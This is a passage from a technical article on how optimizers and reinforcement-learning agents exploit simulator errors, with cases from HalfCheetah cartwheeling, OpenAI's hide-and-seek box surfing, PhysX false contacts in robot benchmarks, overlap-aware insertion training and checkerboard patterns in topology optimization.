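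None of a larger set of 400 evolved programs exceeded the cable's force limit, so Feldt suggested that the cable might be stronger than necessary and that a weaker, possibly cheaper one could be proposed to the client. But even after the repair, the simulator ignored the stretching of the tape, which can make an aircraft oscillate, and the inertia of the hydraulic system. Oscillation can raise the peak force above the value a simple model gives. An engineer would need to measure or model these effects before buying a weaker cable.

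Feldt later deliberately used evolution's ability to find faults in a tool that searches for unusual software tests. He also quoted the evolutionary computing researcher Peter Bentley, who had complained that such bugs are "never reported in any publication". If Bentley was even roughly right, the published cases are a small part of what researchers have seen.

### A cheetah that cartwheeled

The second case involved HalfCheetah, a widely used benchmark in which a simulated two-legged body with six motors at its joints moves in a vertical plane. Its score at each step is essentially its forward speed, and the return is the sum of these scores over an episode of 1,000 steps. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) examines how much better an existing learning algorithm would perform if a computer, rather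 than an expert, chose its settings.

The algorithm was PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). PETS trains several neural networks to predict how the cheetah will move after a given action, then uses them to plan. By default, the planner looks 30 steps ahead and tests 500 sequences of actions, then repeats this four more times, concentrating on sequences similar to the best ones. The agent acts in MuJoCo, records what happens and retrains the networks on the enlarged dataset.

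Zhang and colleagues tuned two groups of settings separately. One controlled how the networks learned, for example how much each batch of data changed them. The other controlled the planner, for example how far ahead it looked. They compared several tuning methods, including population-based training, which is itself a form of evolutionary algorithm:

1. Forty agents train side by side, each with its own settings.
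2. After every five episodes, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%. A copy includes the agent's networks, settings and recorded data.
3. The tuner slightly changes the settings of three quarters of the copies and draws new settings at random for the rest.

Over 300 episodes per agent, this amounts to 12 million steps of experience.

Some agents learned to cartwheel continuously instead of running, which let them build up far more speed. When population-based training tuned the network settings, the five best agents reached an average return of about 50,000. When Zhang and colleagues retrained agents with the best settings from each tuning method, the returns were about ten times those of the expert settings. In some runs, the agent moved so fast that the simulation failed with what the paper calls an overflow error.

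The returns imply the following average speeds. These are derived by dividing each return by 1,000 steps, ignoring any small deduction for motor effort:

| Behavior | Approximate return | Derived average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with expert settings | 5,000 | 5 m/s |
| Fast running | 10,000 | 10 m/s |
| Cartwheeling, five best agents | 50,000 | 50 m/s |

The first row is an estimate based on the tenfold gain. The simulated cheetah moved at 50 m/s (180 km/h), well above a real cheetah's top speed of about 30 m/s.

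*The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the resulting MuJoCo warning, which reported a "Nan, Inf or huge value" in an acceleration after 40.42 simulated seconds. MuJoCo issues this warning for any acceleration above 10¹⁰, which is far below the largest number it can store. Some of the "overflows" may therefore have been huge but finite accelerations.

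### Why a more cautious tuner missed the cartwheel

One variant of population-based training saved the best agents from all earlier stages and periodically used them to replace agents that were doing badly. Zhang and colleagues expected this to reduce the sudden drops in performance common in reinforcement learning. When the variant tuned the planner, its agents reliably learned to run fast instead of cartwheeling, and most finished with returns of around 10,000.

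Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how agents discover the gait. An agent first has to stumble or fall, which lowers its return. With more training, it can turn the fall into a roll and then chain rolls together. Before a stumbling agent could learn to roll, the rewinding tuner tended to replace it with a good runner.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Random search, which gives each agent fixed settings and never replaces it, also left most agents at around 10,000 when it tuned the planner. Time to stumble was therefore not enough to make cartwheeling common. Population-based training could also copy a successful cartwheeler throughout the population. Copying each agent's recorded data also helped. When Zhang and colleagues copied agents without their data, the average return of the top five fell by 25% with planner tuning and by 75% with network tuning.

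Rewinding was not a reliable safeguard either. The learning curves for network tuning are labeled "Simulation Broken" four times, apparently once for each tuning method, including the one that rewinds. When the researchers retrained agents with the best settings from each method, random search and another method with fixed settings outperformed both versions of population-based training on HalfCheetah.

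A simulator can thus appear sound because the search stops too early. A stronger search tests more candidates, which makes it more likely to find a rare defect, and it can also accept a temporary loss to reach a much higher score. PETS and HalfCheetah both existed before this experiment, and better tuning was enough to expose behavior that the expert settings had not produced.

### Which part was the exploit?

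Zhang and colleagues present the returns as a new best result and as evidence that existing algorithms have more potential than people thought. Lambert and colleagues agree about the potential but call the solution "exploitative" and ask for new benchmarks. In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the paper, treats the cartwheel as an example of optimizing a simulator too hard.

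The benchmark allows cartwheeling itself, since the score rewards forward speed and does not require the cheetah to stay on its feet. Anyone who wanted a running gait would have to change the score, because more accurate physics would still allow cartwheeling.

Even a speed of 50 m/s may be consistent with the model's equations. In the standard HalfCheetah model, a step lasts 0.05 seconds, so an episode lasts 50 seconds. Only friction with the ground can push the cheetah forward, and the model's friction coefficient is 0.4. Since the ground supports the cheetah's weight on average, its average acceleration cannot exceed

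0.4 × 9.81 m/s² = 3.9 m/s²

A cheetah that started from rest and accelerated at this rate for the whole episode would reach 196 m/s and average 98 m/s. An average of 50 m/s needs only about half that acceleration, so friction alone does not rule it out, although this calculation does not prove that the motors could produce such a motion.

Air resistance would also limit a real machine. The standard model omits it as a simplification, not because of a numerical error. The model has a total mass of 14 kg, so the friction limit allows a forward force of at most 55 N. If the body had a drag area of 0.1 m², a rough guess for its size, air would push back with about 150 N at 50 m/s. The machine could not go much faster than 30 m/s, however good its controller.

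The friction limit rules out infinite speed even without air, so the runs that ended in a warning must have involved a numerical failure. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, calling it a bug in MuJoCo in one place and a bug in the HalfCheetah environment in another. Fast rotation probably contributed. If the cheetah rolled like a wheel with a radius of half a meter, it would turn 16 times per second at 50 m/s. MuJoCo advances the standard model in time steps of 10 ms, so the body would rotate by 57 degrees between updates. The forces that keep the legs attached change direction as the body turns, and an engine that treats them as constant over such a large angle will make substantial errors.

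It is unclear how much of the speed came from numerical error. Repeating the simulation with a smaller time step could help to find out. At a time step of 1 ms, the same wheel would turn by less than 6 degrees per update, although the trained agents might need some retraining to adapt to the slightly different motion. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Benchmarks with a maximum reward

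Google DeepMind had already published a benchmark, *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), that removes the incentive for extreme speed. The designers ran several learning agents on their MuJoCo tasks and revised each task until the physics seemed "stable and non-exploitable". Using agents to expose errors before release addresses Sims's warning about energy leaks, but it can miss errors that those agents don't exploit. HalfCheetah's history suggests that such errors can go unnoticed for years until someone tunes an old algorithm better.

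The Control Suite's second safeguard is a limit on reward, which helps even if some physics errors go undetected. In almost all its tasks, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the return over 1,000 steps cannot exceed 1,000. In its version of the cheetah task, the reward rises with speed up to 10 m/s and then stays constant, so a cartwheel at 50 m/s, or even at infinite speed, would earn no more per step than a run at 10 m/s. An agent could still use a physics error to reach 10 m/s, but it would gain no extra reward by using one to go faster.

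Not all later benchmarks have adopted this limit. The HalfCheetah task in Gymnasium, the maintained successor to the original benchmark collection, still has no maximum reward for speed. MuJoCo Playground (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) includes GPU versions of the Control Suite tasks with bounded rewards. It also ends an episode if a position or velocity becomes NaN. Each further step could only have added to the return, so an agent that breaks the simulation loses reward. The same rule could encourage breaking the simulation in a task like Feldt's, where the score consists of penalties and ending a landing early may avoid some of them. There, the simulator would have to give the maximum penalty to any run that produces a NaN.

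## Hide-and-seek agents that abused contact physics

Capping the reward removes the gain from extreme speed, but an optimizer can still exploit a physics error that helps it reach the cap. This happened at OpenAI when Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek for a reward of at most 1 per step. Agents learned to ride on boxes, force ramps out through the arena walls, launch themselves into the air with a ramp, and run off with a box and never come back. Only the two ramp exploits seem to involve contact errors. Box riding, the best known of the four, comes from the rule for how agents move.

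### The game and its six strategies

The game ran in MuJoCo. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an arena with fixed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. An agent could push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it. According to the notes OpenAI published with the code, the researchers added grabbing and locking as game rules on top of MuJoCo's physics simulation.

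An episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earned any reward. At each later step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Nothing in the reward referred to boxes or ramps.

The agents learned by reinforcement learning in self-play, which means that they trained against opponents that were learning too. A single neural network controlled both teams. New strategies appeared in this order:

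| Strategy | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early in training |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers ride boxes to the forts ("box surfing") | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building a fort | 458 million |

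The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others from the paper. The agents had played about 90 billion steps by the time surfing appeared. Bowen Baker told Inverse that all the games took less than five days.

A smaller or less varied experiment might never have exposed surfing. When the researchers cut the batch size, the amount of experience used for each learning update, to a quarter of the standard or less, the agents never got as far as locking the ramps. In arenas with randomly placed walls, the agents found all six strategies even when the team size and the number of boxes were fixed. Without those walls they found at most four, so surfing never appeared.

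### Where each exploit came from

| Behavior | Likely source | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers surf on boxes | Rules for moving and grabbing | Nothing reported |
| Hiders push ramps out through walls | Contact errors | Penalty for taking objects outside, in a simpler arena only |
| Seekers launch themselves with a ramp | Probably contact errors | Nothing reported |
| Hiders run away with boxes | Missing boundary | Penalty for leaving the play area |

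The evidence for surfing is much better than for the other exploits. Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes moved and how many the agents locked across three independent training runs. Box movement during the main phase rose slightly when the seekers learned to surf, and hiders locked more boxes during the preparation phase when they learned to defend against it. These statistics don't give the share of games in which a seeker surfed.

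The paper covers the other behaviors in one sentence, which mentions hiders running away behind boxes and agents exploiting unspecified "inaccuracies of the physics simulations". The details come from videos and captions in OpenAI's accompanying blog post and from press reports. These sources establish that the behaviors occurred, but not how often.

**Surfing.** The boxes were too tall to climb without a ramp, so a seeker dragged a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp and jumped onto the box. The seeker then grabbed the box it was standing on, drove it across the arena to the fort and jumped in.

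This worked because the move action applied a force directly to the agent, whether or not the agent was touching the ground. Grabbing joined the agent to the box, so the force moved both. If the agent has mass m, the box has mass M and the friction coefficient between box and floor is μ, a steady horizontal force F makes the pair slide when

F > μ(m + M)g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A person who stands on a real box can't do this. To push herself forward, she has to push the box backward equally hard, and if she also holds on to the box, the two forces on it cancel. She could shift the box a little at a time by jerking her body, but she couldn't glide across the room on it.

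Agents could surf on boxes because the simulation left out the backward push that a moving agent would exert on the box beneath it. Surfing therefore resulted from a modeling simplification rather than a numerical artifact. A real robot with a large enough fan on its back could surf in the same way, because the fan would push against the air instead of the box.

The researchers could have prevented surfing by applying an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent stood on, or by disabling the move action when the agent was off the floor, but they report neither change. The paper lists surfing among the inaccuracies that agents exploited, but also counts it as one of the six strategies that demonstrate the agents' growing skill. Both descriptions are fair, because dragging a box to a ramp to reach a fort takes planning, even though the last part of the trip depends on a force that a walking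 body could not produce.

Hiders learned to "abuse contact physics" to remove ramps from the play area, according to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings. Inverse adds that they pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles. The simulator, MuJoCo, resists overlap with a force that grows as objects sink into each other, so a hard enough push at an awkward angle may get through, although Quanta Magazine describes the simulator as stopping agents from walking through walls.

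None of these accounts explains the mechanism. The hider may have driven the thin edge of the ramp past the middle of the wall. The shortest way to remove the overlap would then be outward, so depenetration would push the ramp out of the arena instead of back in. The angle would matter because it affects how deep the edge goes and which way the engine pushes it. If this is right, thicker walls or a smaller time step would make the exploit harder.

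Pushing a ramp outside was a better defense than locking it, because seekers could still climb a locked ramp, which is how they got onto the boxes. With both ramps gone, they could not climb into a fort or start surfing.

The researchers also built a simpler arena for illustration, where hiders couldn't lock ramps, so throwing them out would have been even more attractive. Both teams lost reward there for taking an object outside, and the hiders learned to pull the ramp into their room and then block the doors with boxes. Baker and colleagues don't say whether they added this penalty because of the exploit. The penalty removes the incentive to push ramps through walls but doesn't fix the contact error.

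**Launches.** In its announcement on Twitter, reproduced by The Sociable, OpenAI wrote that seekers who run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle can "launch themselves upward". Some of this could be ordinary physics, since a ramp turns forward motion into upward motion. An agent that reaches the ramp at speed v and gains no further energy can rise by at most

height = v² / 2g

The agent would need to arrive at 4.4 m/s to rise 1 m from its speed alone, though the move action can add some energy while it climbs. Any height that its speed and the move action can't explain would have to come from an error, most likely from overlap between the ramp, the wall and the agent.

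If the engine removes an overlap in about 20 ms, MuJoCo's default correction time, a launch at 4.4 m/s requires an overlap of roughly 9 cm. That is deep for an object resting on a floor, but less surprising for a ramp that a running agent jams against a wall. Packt Hub's summary lists the launch as "ramp exploitation", which suggests that it went beyond a normal jump, but OpenAI published no speeds or heights to check this against.

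Rerunning the simulation with a smaller time step could help show which exploits rely on numerical errors. Surfing should still work, while the launches and the escaping ramps should weaken or disappear if they depend on contact errors. OpenAI released its code with some trained agents, but it is unclear from the notes whether any of them use the ramp exploits.

**Running away.** Before the researchers penalized agents for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learned to pick up a box and run with it endlessly. The physics engine computed this correctly. The box made the hiders hard to see, and the world had no edge to stop them.

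Baker and colleagues responded by giving a reward of −10 to any agent that went too far outside an 18 m square. If the penalty applies at every step, a hider outside the square gets at most −9 per step, even when its whole team is hidden. A hider seen inside the square gets −1, so running away no longer increases its reward.

Penalties don't always work this well. In a variant of the game, seekers scored by collecting food, and the researchers hoped that hiders would build a large fort around it. The hiders instead pushed the seekers into a corner while they were still immobile and walled them in with boxes. This trick needed no physics error, only the rule that seekers could not move during preparation. The game already had a small penalty for hiders who went near the walls after the preparation phase, meant to keep them close to the food. The researchers tried changing when it applied:

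| Penalty for hiders near a wall | Training before the trick appeared |
|---|---|
| None | 35 billion samples |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion samples |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion samples |

With the strictest penalty, the hiders stayed away from the walls and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. The penalty made the trick slower to learn but did not prevent it.

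### What competition adds

In the aircraft brake and cheetah simulations, a given behavior earned the same score throughout the search. In hide-and-seek, the reward for a behavior also depends on what the opponents do. The rules that allow surfing were there from the first episode, but surfing is worth learning only if

seekers' reward with surfing > seekers' reward with their best other strategy

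While the ramps were free, a seeker could drag one to the fort and climb in, so surfing offered little extra. The defect that allowed surfing had made almost no difference for 110 million episodes when the hiders began to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. Seekers could then no longer use the simpler method, and surfing could decide games.

The seekers needed another 270 million episodes to find the exploit. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had suspected that training was finished once the hiders were locking ramps. If they had stopped then, they would have had no sign that the move action was a problem.

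The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because Baker and colleagues did not train seekers against a fixed team of ramp-locking hiders, which would have given the seekers the same reason to surf. Surfing probably took so long to appear partly because it is hard to discover, since a seeker gets no extra reward until it has completed a long sequence of actions. Competition clearly did produce the ramp-locking opponent without anyone having to think of it. A tester who writes the opponents by hand will find only the defects that those opponents make useful.

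Competition can also hide a defect again. Once hiders lock every box during the preparation phase, seekers have nothing to surf on. Someone who watched only fully trained teams might see no surfing, even though the hiders learned to lock every box because of the faulty move action.

The defense also took time, and teams of one or two hiders often couldn't lock all the boxes before time ran out. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had discovered the defense. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

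These exploits were hard to detect from the reward alone. Inside the play area, one team's gain is the other's loss, and neither can earn more than 1 per step. A seeker that surfs into a fort gets the same reward as one that walks in through an open door, so no score could stand out as the cheetah's return of 50,000 did.

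## Robot manipulation: contact errors that decide whether a task succeeds

In an October 2026 audit of robot benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues recorded every physics step of thousands of simulated episodes. They found that the physics engine often threw an object out of its container after the robot had placed it correctly, and they traced many of these failures to a single constant in PhysX's code. This evidence is much more exact than the evidence for the hide-and-seek ramp exploits, whose mechanism is partly a guess because OpenAI published no measurements of how deeply the ramps overlapped the walls.

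### A can that flew out of its basket

One task in the RoboTwin benchmark is to put a can in a basket. Zhou and colleagues tested LingBot-VA, a robot control policy that predicts future video together with its actions. In one episode, it placed the can in the basket and let go. Within a single 4 ms step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. The can weighs 10 g, so it gained about 2.4 J, enough to send it almost 25 m straight up without air resistance.

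The benchmark's success check looks only at the outcome, so it can't distinguish this launch from a clumsy placement. Zhou and colleagues therefore built SimuGuard, a tool that saves the motor commands, motions and contacts at every step. It flags a launch in three stages:

1. It looks for an object that touched something in the last 40 ms, moves faster than 0.5 m/s and changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step. The object must then travel at least 4 cm, either flying free or colliding violently with its container.
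2. It discards the event unless the object moves more than 1.5 times as fast as its fall could explain.
3. It discards the event if the robot was pushing another body into the object at a similar speed.

Five robotics engineers judged the motion implausible in 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task and in none of 20 difficult comparison clips.

To find out whether a launch changed the outcome, SimuGuard rebuilds the scene and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step. For 96 failed episodes, these replays matched the recordings exactly over 2.42 million steps. SimuGuard then repeats the episode, but from 0.1 s before the launch until 0.2 s after it, it limits the speed at which the engine can push the launched object out of an overlap to 1 m/s. The same limit changed no outcome in 133 episodes without a launch, so a changed outcome is good evidence that the launch mattered.

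### How PhysX found an overlap between separate objects

At the 99 launches in the can task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between can and basket. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the parts in question were actually a median of 15 mm apart. The error arises as follows:

1. PhysX represents the can as 22 small convex blocks and the basket as 54. For each nearby pair of blocks, it needs the two closest points.
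2. It searches for them with an algorithm called GJK, after its inventors Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi. GJK subtracts the points of one block from those of the other. The differences form a new convex shape, whose distance from the origin equals the gap between the blocks. The algorithm closes in on the origin with points, segments, triangles and tetrahedra built from the corners of this shape.
3. A triangle with almost no area has no reliable orientation, so PhysX replaces it with a segment. Version 5.3.1 does this whenever |ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³, where ab and ac are two edges of the triangle in meters. The length of the cross product is twice the triangle's area, so the rule rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm². The small blocks of a thin wall produce many usable triangles below that size.
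4. Without the triangle, the search stops early and returns points that are not the closest. It also skips the check of whether the blocks are near enough to touch.
5. From the wrong points, PhysX selects a face on the far side of a block. Measured from that face, the distance to the other block is negative, which the engine treats as an overlap. The reported depth equals the real gap plus the thickness of the block.
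6. The contact solver removes this overlap within one time step.

For the median overlap, the last step implies a speed of

21.5 mm / 4 ms = 5.4 m/s

The median change in speed that Zhou and colleagues measured was 4.36 m/s, close to the estimate. The estimate doesn't explain the fastest launches, though. The can that left at 22 m/s had a reported overlap of 27.5 mm, for which the estimate gives only 6.9 m/s. The estimate also implies that halving the time step would double the speed, so a refinement test would change the result without removing the error.

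PhysX checked each triangle by comparing the square of an area, measured in meters, with 2⁻²³, the relative rounding error of a 32-bit number. That constant makes sense as a limit on a ratio, but used this way it made the result depend on the triangle's size. PhysX 5.4.0 uses 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects only triangles smaller than about 0.06 mm². Zhou and colleagues ran the contact code on recorded positions from 20 false contacts. The code reproduced all 20 with the old constant and none with the new one, while four real contacts kept their depth. NVIDIA had therefore already released a version without this error, but SAPIEN, the simulator RoboTwin runs on, still included PhysX 5.3.1.

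### What happens after an overlap

In the test with 300 can positions, PhysX threw the can in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. Nearly all the cans started in a real overlap, so the false contact did not affect the results, and the test isolates how each engine responds to an overlap.

| Engine and setting | Exit speed (m/s) | Time to remove the overlap (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 8.77 | 2.6 |
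| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 6.86 | 3.3 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 16.78 | 1.4 |
| PhysX, correction limited to 1 m/s | 1.36 | 16.5 |
| MuJoCo, default | 0.56 | 38.6 |
| MuJoCo, shorter correction time | 1.99 | 10.6 |

More solver iterations, which normally make a simulation more accurate, nearly doubled the exit speed in PhysX. Under RoboTwin's settings, the median exit speed was 0.13 m/s for overlaps less than 10 mm deep and 9.4 m/s for deeper ones.

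MuJoCo's slower correction limits the damage from a contact error but does not prevent it. In a LIBERO task, MuJoCo computed an overlap of 242.8 mm between a mug and a plate of the microwave, while its own distance measurement gave 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s, far below the 121 m/s needed to remove that overlap in one 2 ms step.

Slowing the correction in PhysX also has side effects. When Zhou and colleagues kept the 1 m/s limit on for entire runs, LingBot-VA's success rate on another basket task fell from 90% to 50%. Replacing the constant is a better fix for the false contact because it doesn't change how the simulator responds to real overlaps.

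### How the errors changed the scores

Most launches occurred in five RoboTwin tasks that involve placing objects in thin-walled containers. Zhou and colleagues tested LingBot-VA and a second policy, HyVLA, which turns images and a written instruction into actions.

| Result on the five container tasks | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 260 | 100 |
| Failures | 44 | 10 |
| Failures with a launch | 40 | 6 |
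| Of these, succeeded in the corrected replay | 21 | 4 |
| Successes with a launch | 19 | 4 |
| Of these, failed in the corrected replay | 10 | 3 |
| Reported success rate | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Corrected success rate | 87.3% | 91.0% |

The errors also produced successes. Most of LingBot-VA's successful runs in which an object was launched came from the can task, where a can may fly up and land back in the basket. A benchmark that reran only its failures would therefore overcorrect, because it would still count these successes.

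A replay repeats the recorded motions even if the object is now somewhere else, so new runs are a better test of the repair. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs with the new constant, compared with 89 with the old one, and the number of runs with a launch fell from 12 to zero. The evidence from HyVLA is stronger because the sample is larger. HyVLA succeeded in 290 of 300 runs with the new constant, compared with 269 with the old one, and the number of runs with a launch fell from 40 to 1. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's results barely changed, with 719 successes in 780 runs using the new constant and 721 using the old one.

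Zhou and colleagues also compared five policies in both versions of the engine and on a real two-armed robot:

| Policy | Original engine (of 100) | Repaired engine (of 100) | Real robot (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 24 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 23 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 21 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 20 |
| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 10 |

The original engine ranks HyVLA first, while the repaired engine's ranking matches the robot's except for a tie. This agreement is encouraging but fragile, because HyVLA's 290 successes in 300 runs equal 96.7%, which would put it ahead of LingBot-VLA, and the rankings would no longer match. The two policies differ by only one trial on the robot.

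### What an optimizer could do with these errors

Zhou and colleagues tested finished policies that were no longer learning, so nothing in the audit was being optimized to exploit the error. Launches also occurred in RoboTwin's own scripted demonstration, which follows fixed rules and is given the exact position of every object. The script failed in 22 starting scenes of the can task. Sixteen of these failures included a launch, and 13 of those 16 runs succeeded with the slower correction. The audit therefore measures how often engines produce errors that an optimizer could exploit, not how often optimizers exploit them.

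Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, 80 of LingBot-VA's 2,060 episodes contained a launch. At that rate, a million training episodes would include almost 40,000 with a launch.

Launches were also common in RoboDojo, another PhysX benchmark, occurring in 7 of 40 episodes with one policy. RoboDojo uses the GPU version of PhysX, where the faulty constant has no effect, so updating the constant would not make every PhysX benchmark safe. Zhou and colleagues have not yet traced the cause of RoboDojo's false contacts. The two MuJoCo benchmarks had fewer and slower launches, in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes. Their tasks differ from RoboTwin's, so these rates are not a direct comparison of the engines.

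Whether an optimizer exploits an error depends on the score. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 19 of 59 episodes with a launch (32%) and 197 of 201 without one (98%). Training on these tasks would therefore favor policies that avoid launches. A policy might learn to release the can far from the basket wall, a precaution that real baskets don't require. If the score rewarded height or distance, as it did for Sims's jumpers, the same launch would raise the score substantially.

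Sticking could be more useful to a robot, since an object that clings to the fingers needs no proper grip. In RoboLab, a third PhysX benchmark, Zhou and colleagues flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes in which the gripper had opened but the object still moved at least 10 cm with the fingers. They checked 20 clips, and in 10 of them the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it. Only 5 of the 179 flagged episodes succeeded, so these policies gained little from sticking.

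A simulation error can complete a task without any action by the robot. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (Pham, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot had to close a suitcase. In one version of the suitcase, inconsistent joint settings made the lid shut abruptly as soon as the simulation began.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a problem with simulating a robot gripper whose links form closed loops. PhysX does not support such loops, and a simulated gripper with unconstrained joints bends like a spring. The real gripper does not bend this way, so the researchers coupled the joints rigidly to keep a policy from exploiting the error.

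### Training that discounts overlap

In *IndustReal* (2023), Tang, Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA and several universities tried to stop a robot from learning from inaccurately simulated contacts. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated arm to insert pegs into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. At that scale, a 1 mm overlap between the simulated parts is enough to let a misaligned peg slide in through the edge of the hole.

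After each episode, their program places 1,000 sample points on and inside the peg and finds the deepest one that lies within the solid part of the socket. Call this depth d. The training then follows a simple rule:

- If d is greater than 1 mm, ignore the episode when updating the policy.
- Otherwise, multiply the episode's return by 1 − tanh(d/ε), where ε is a fixed length that sets how quickly the weight falls.

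If ε were 1 mm, an episode with an overlap of 0.1 mm would keep 90% of its return and one with 0.5 mm would keep 54%. The robot would then gain more from a clean insertion than from an equally successful one with overlap. The multiplication works only for positive returns, because in a task scored by penalties, shrinking a negative return would reward overlap.

Tang and colleagues compared four versions of the training in simulation, with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. The success rate stayed below 40% without the rule and with either half of it alone. With the full rule, it reached 84.9% to 87.6%, depending on how much overlap they allowed when counting a trial as a success.

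This is strong evidence that the rule helped the robot learn, but not that it stopped a successful exploit. Without the rule, the robot scored below 40% whether every success counted or only clean insertions did. If it had learned to push pegs through solid material, it should have scored well by the first count and badly by the second. Episodes with deep overlap may instead have given the learning algorithm misleading information. It is also unclear why neither half of the rule helped by itself.

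The trained policies then worked on a real arm without further training:

| Parts | Insertion in simulation | Insertion on the real robot | Full task on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegs | 88.6% | 46 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Gears | 82.0% | 37 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Electrical plugs | Not trained | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In the full task, the robot also had to find, pick up and carry each part. Most failed insertions came from parts that slipped in the gripper or wedged in the hole, which are friction problems rather than overlap problems. The whole system transferred well to the real robot, but the real results do not isolate the effect of the overlap rule, because Tang and colleagues compared versions of the rule only in simulation. The system also included a new reward for alignment, a curriculum that varied the starting height, and a controller that corrected steady errors on the real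 arm.

### What newer work does

Simulated training for insertion has since improved. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained one policy on a simulated hexagonal peg, and the policy succeeded in 95.0% of trials across eight real insertion tasks it was not trained on. According to the abstract, this result came from smoother force signals, a change that stabilizes learning, and a reward that coordinates alignment with insertion.

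Other researchers try to make the contacts themselves more realistic. In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) started with one real demonstration of a robot putting a 40 mm block into a 42 mm hole. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the simulated collision shapes until replaying the robot's actions moved the block much as it had moved in reality. The replay also gave the order in which the robot, block and box touched. Training then rewarded the policy for making the same contacts in the same order, and ended an episode early if overlap became severe.

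On the real robot, the policy inserted the block in 16 of 20 trials. A policy trained with the original shapes and a hand-written reward succeeded in 6, one with only the better shapes in 10, and one with only the contact reward in 4. The contact reward therefore seems to help only when the shapes are accurate, although 20 trials per version are too few to establish the size of each effect. Kim and colleagues say that ordinary training transfers poorly because policies exploit unrealistic contacts. Their results fit that explanation, but inaccurate shapes could also cause failures without any exploitation.

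Kim and colleagues also found that contact errors can arise when an engine runs out of memory. Engines on graphics processors reserve a fixed amount of memory for contacts. When the team simulated every sphere of their objects in 512 or more parallel scenes, the contacts no longer fit, so the engine dropped some of them and training broke down in all three runs. They avoided this by simulating only the spheres that had touched something in the demonstration and penalizing the policy when the other spheres came too close.

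*Real-IKEA* (2026) also improves contact geometry, in this case for furniture. It argues that robust manipulation depends on accurate geometry and realistic resistance. A policy trained with both should learn to use a handle's shape instead of depending on friction.

A more cautious approach limits what the robot learns from simulation. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025), a robot hand used a simplified simulation only to learn the basic finger motions for turning nuts and screwdrivers. People then operated the real robot remotely using those motions, and the final policy learned from the recordings. A simulator error could still produce a poor finger motion, but the final policy learned from motions the real robot had carried out.

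Few researchers report whether their trained policies still rely on overlap. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes Omnigrasp, a method for simulated hands with a 94.6% grasp success rate. Its developers state that they omit overlap measurements. Another method limits overlap in the reference motion the policy is meant to copy, but does not measure it again after the policy has run. The survey recommends starting from a format that reports the maximum overlap and the share of frames in which it exceeds 2 mm. Measuring both on the policy's own motion would reveal a grasp that succeeds only because the fingers pass into the object.

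## Checkerboard structures in computer-optimized mechanical parts

Numerical errors can also distort the design of objects that do not move. In topology optimization, a program computes where a mechanical part should have material or holes. Early results often contained checkerboard regions of alternating solid and empty squares. The simulation rated these regions as stiff, but they would have been very weak in a real part because the solid squares touched only at their corners.

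### How the program distributes material

The engineer specifies the space available, the supports, the load and the maximum amount of material. The program divides the space into small cells called finite elements, often squares in two-dimensional problems. It then computes how the part deforms, but only at points called nodes. The simplest square element has four nodes, one at each corner, and the program interpolates between them to estimate the displacement elsewhere in the element. Neighboring elements share nodes.

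Each element has a density ρ, which is 1 if the element is solid and 0 if it is empty. The program looks for the densities that minimize compliance, which measures how far the part gives way:

compliance = load × displacement at the loaded points

A mesh of only 600 elements allows about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations of solid and empty, far too many to test. Most programs therefore allow intermediate densities but make them a poor use of material. In the popular SIMP method (simple isotropic material with penalization), the rule is

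stiffness of an element = ρᵖ × stiffness of solid material

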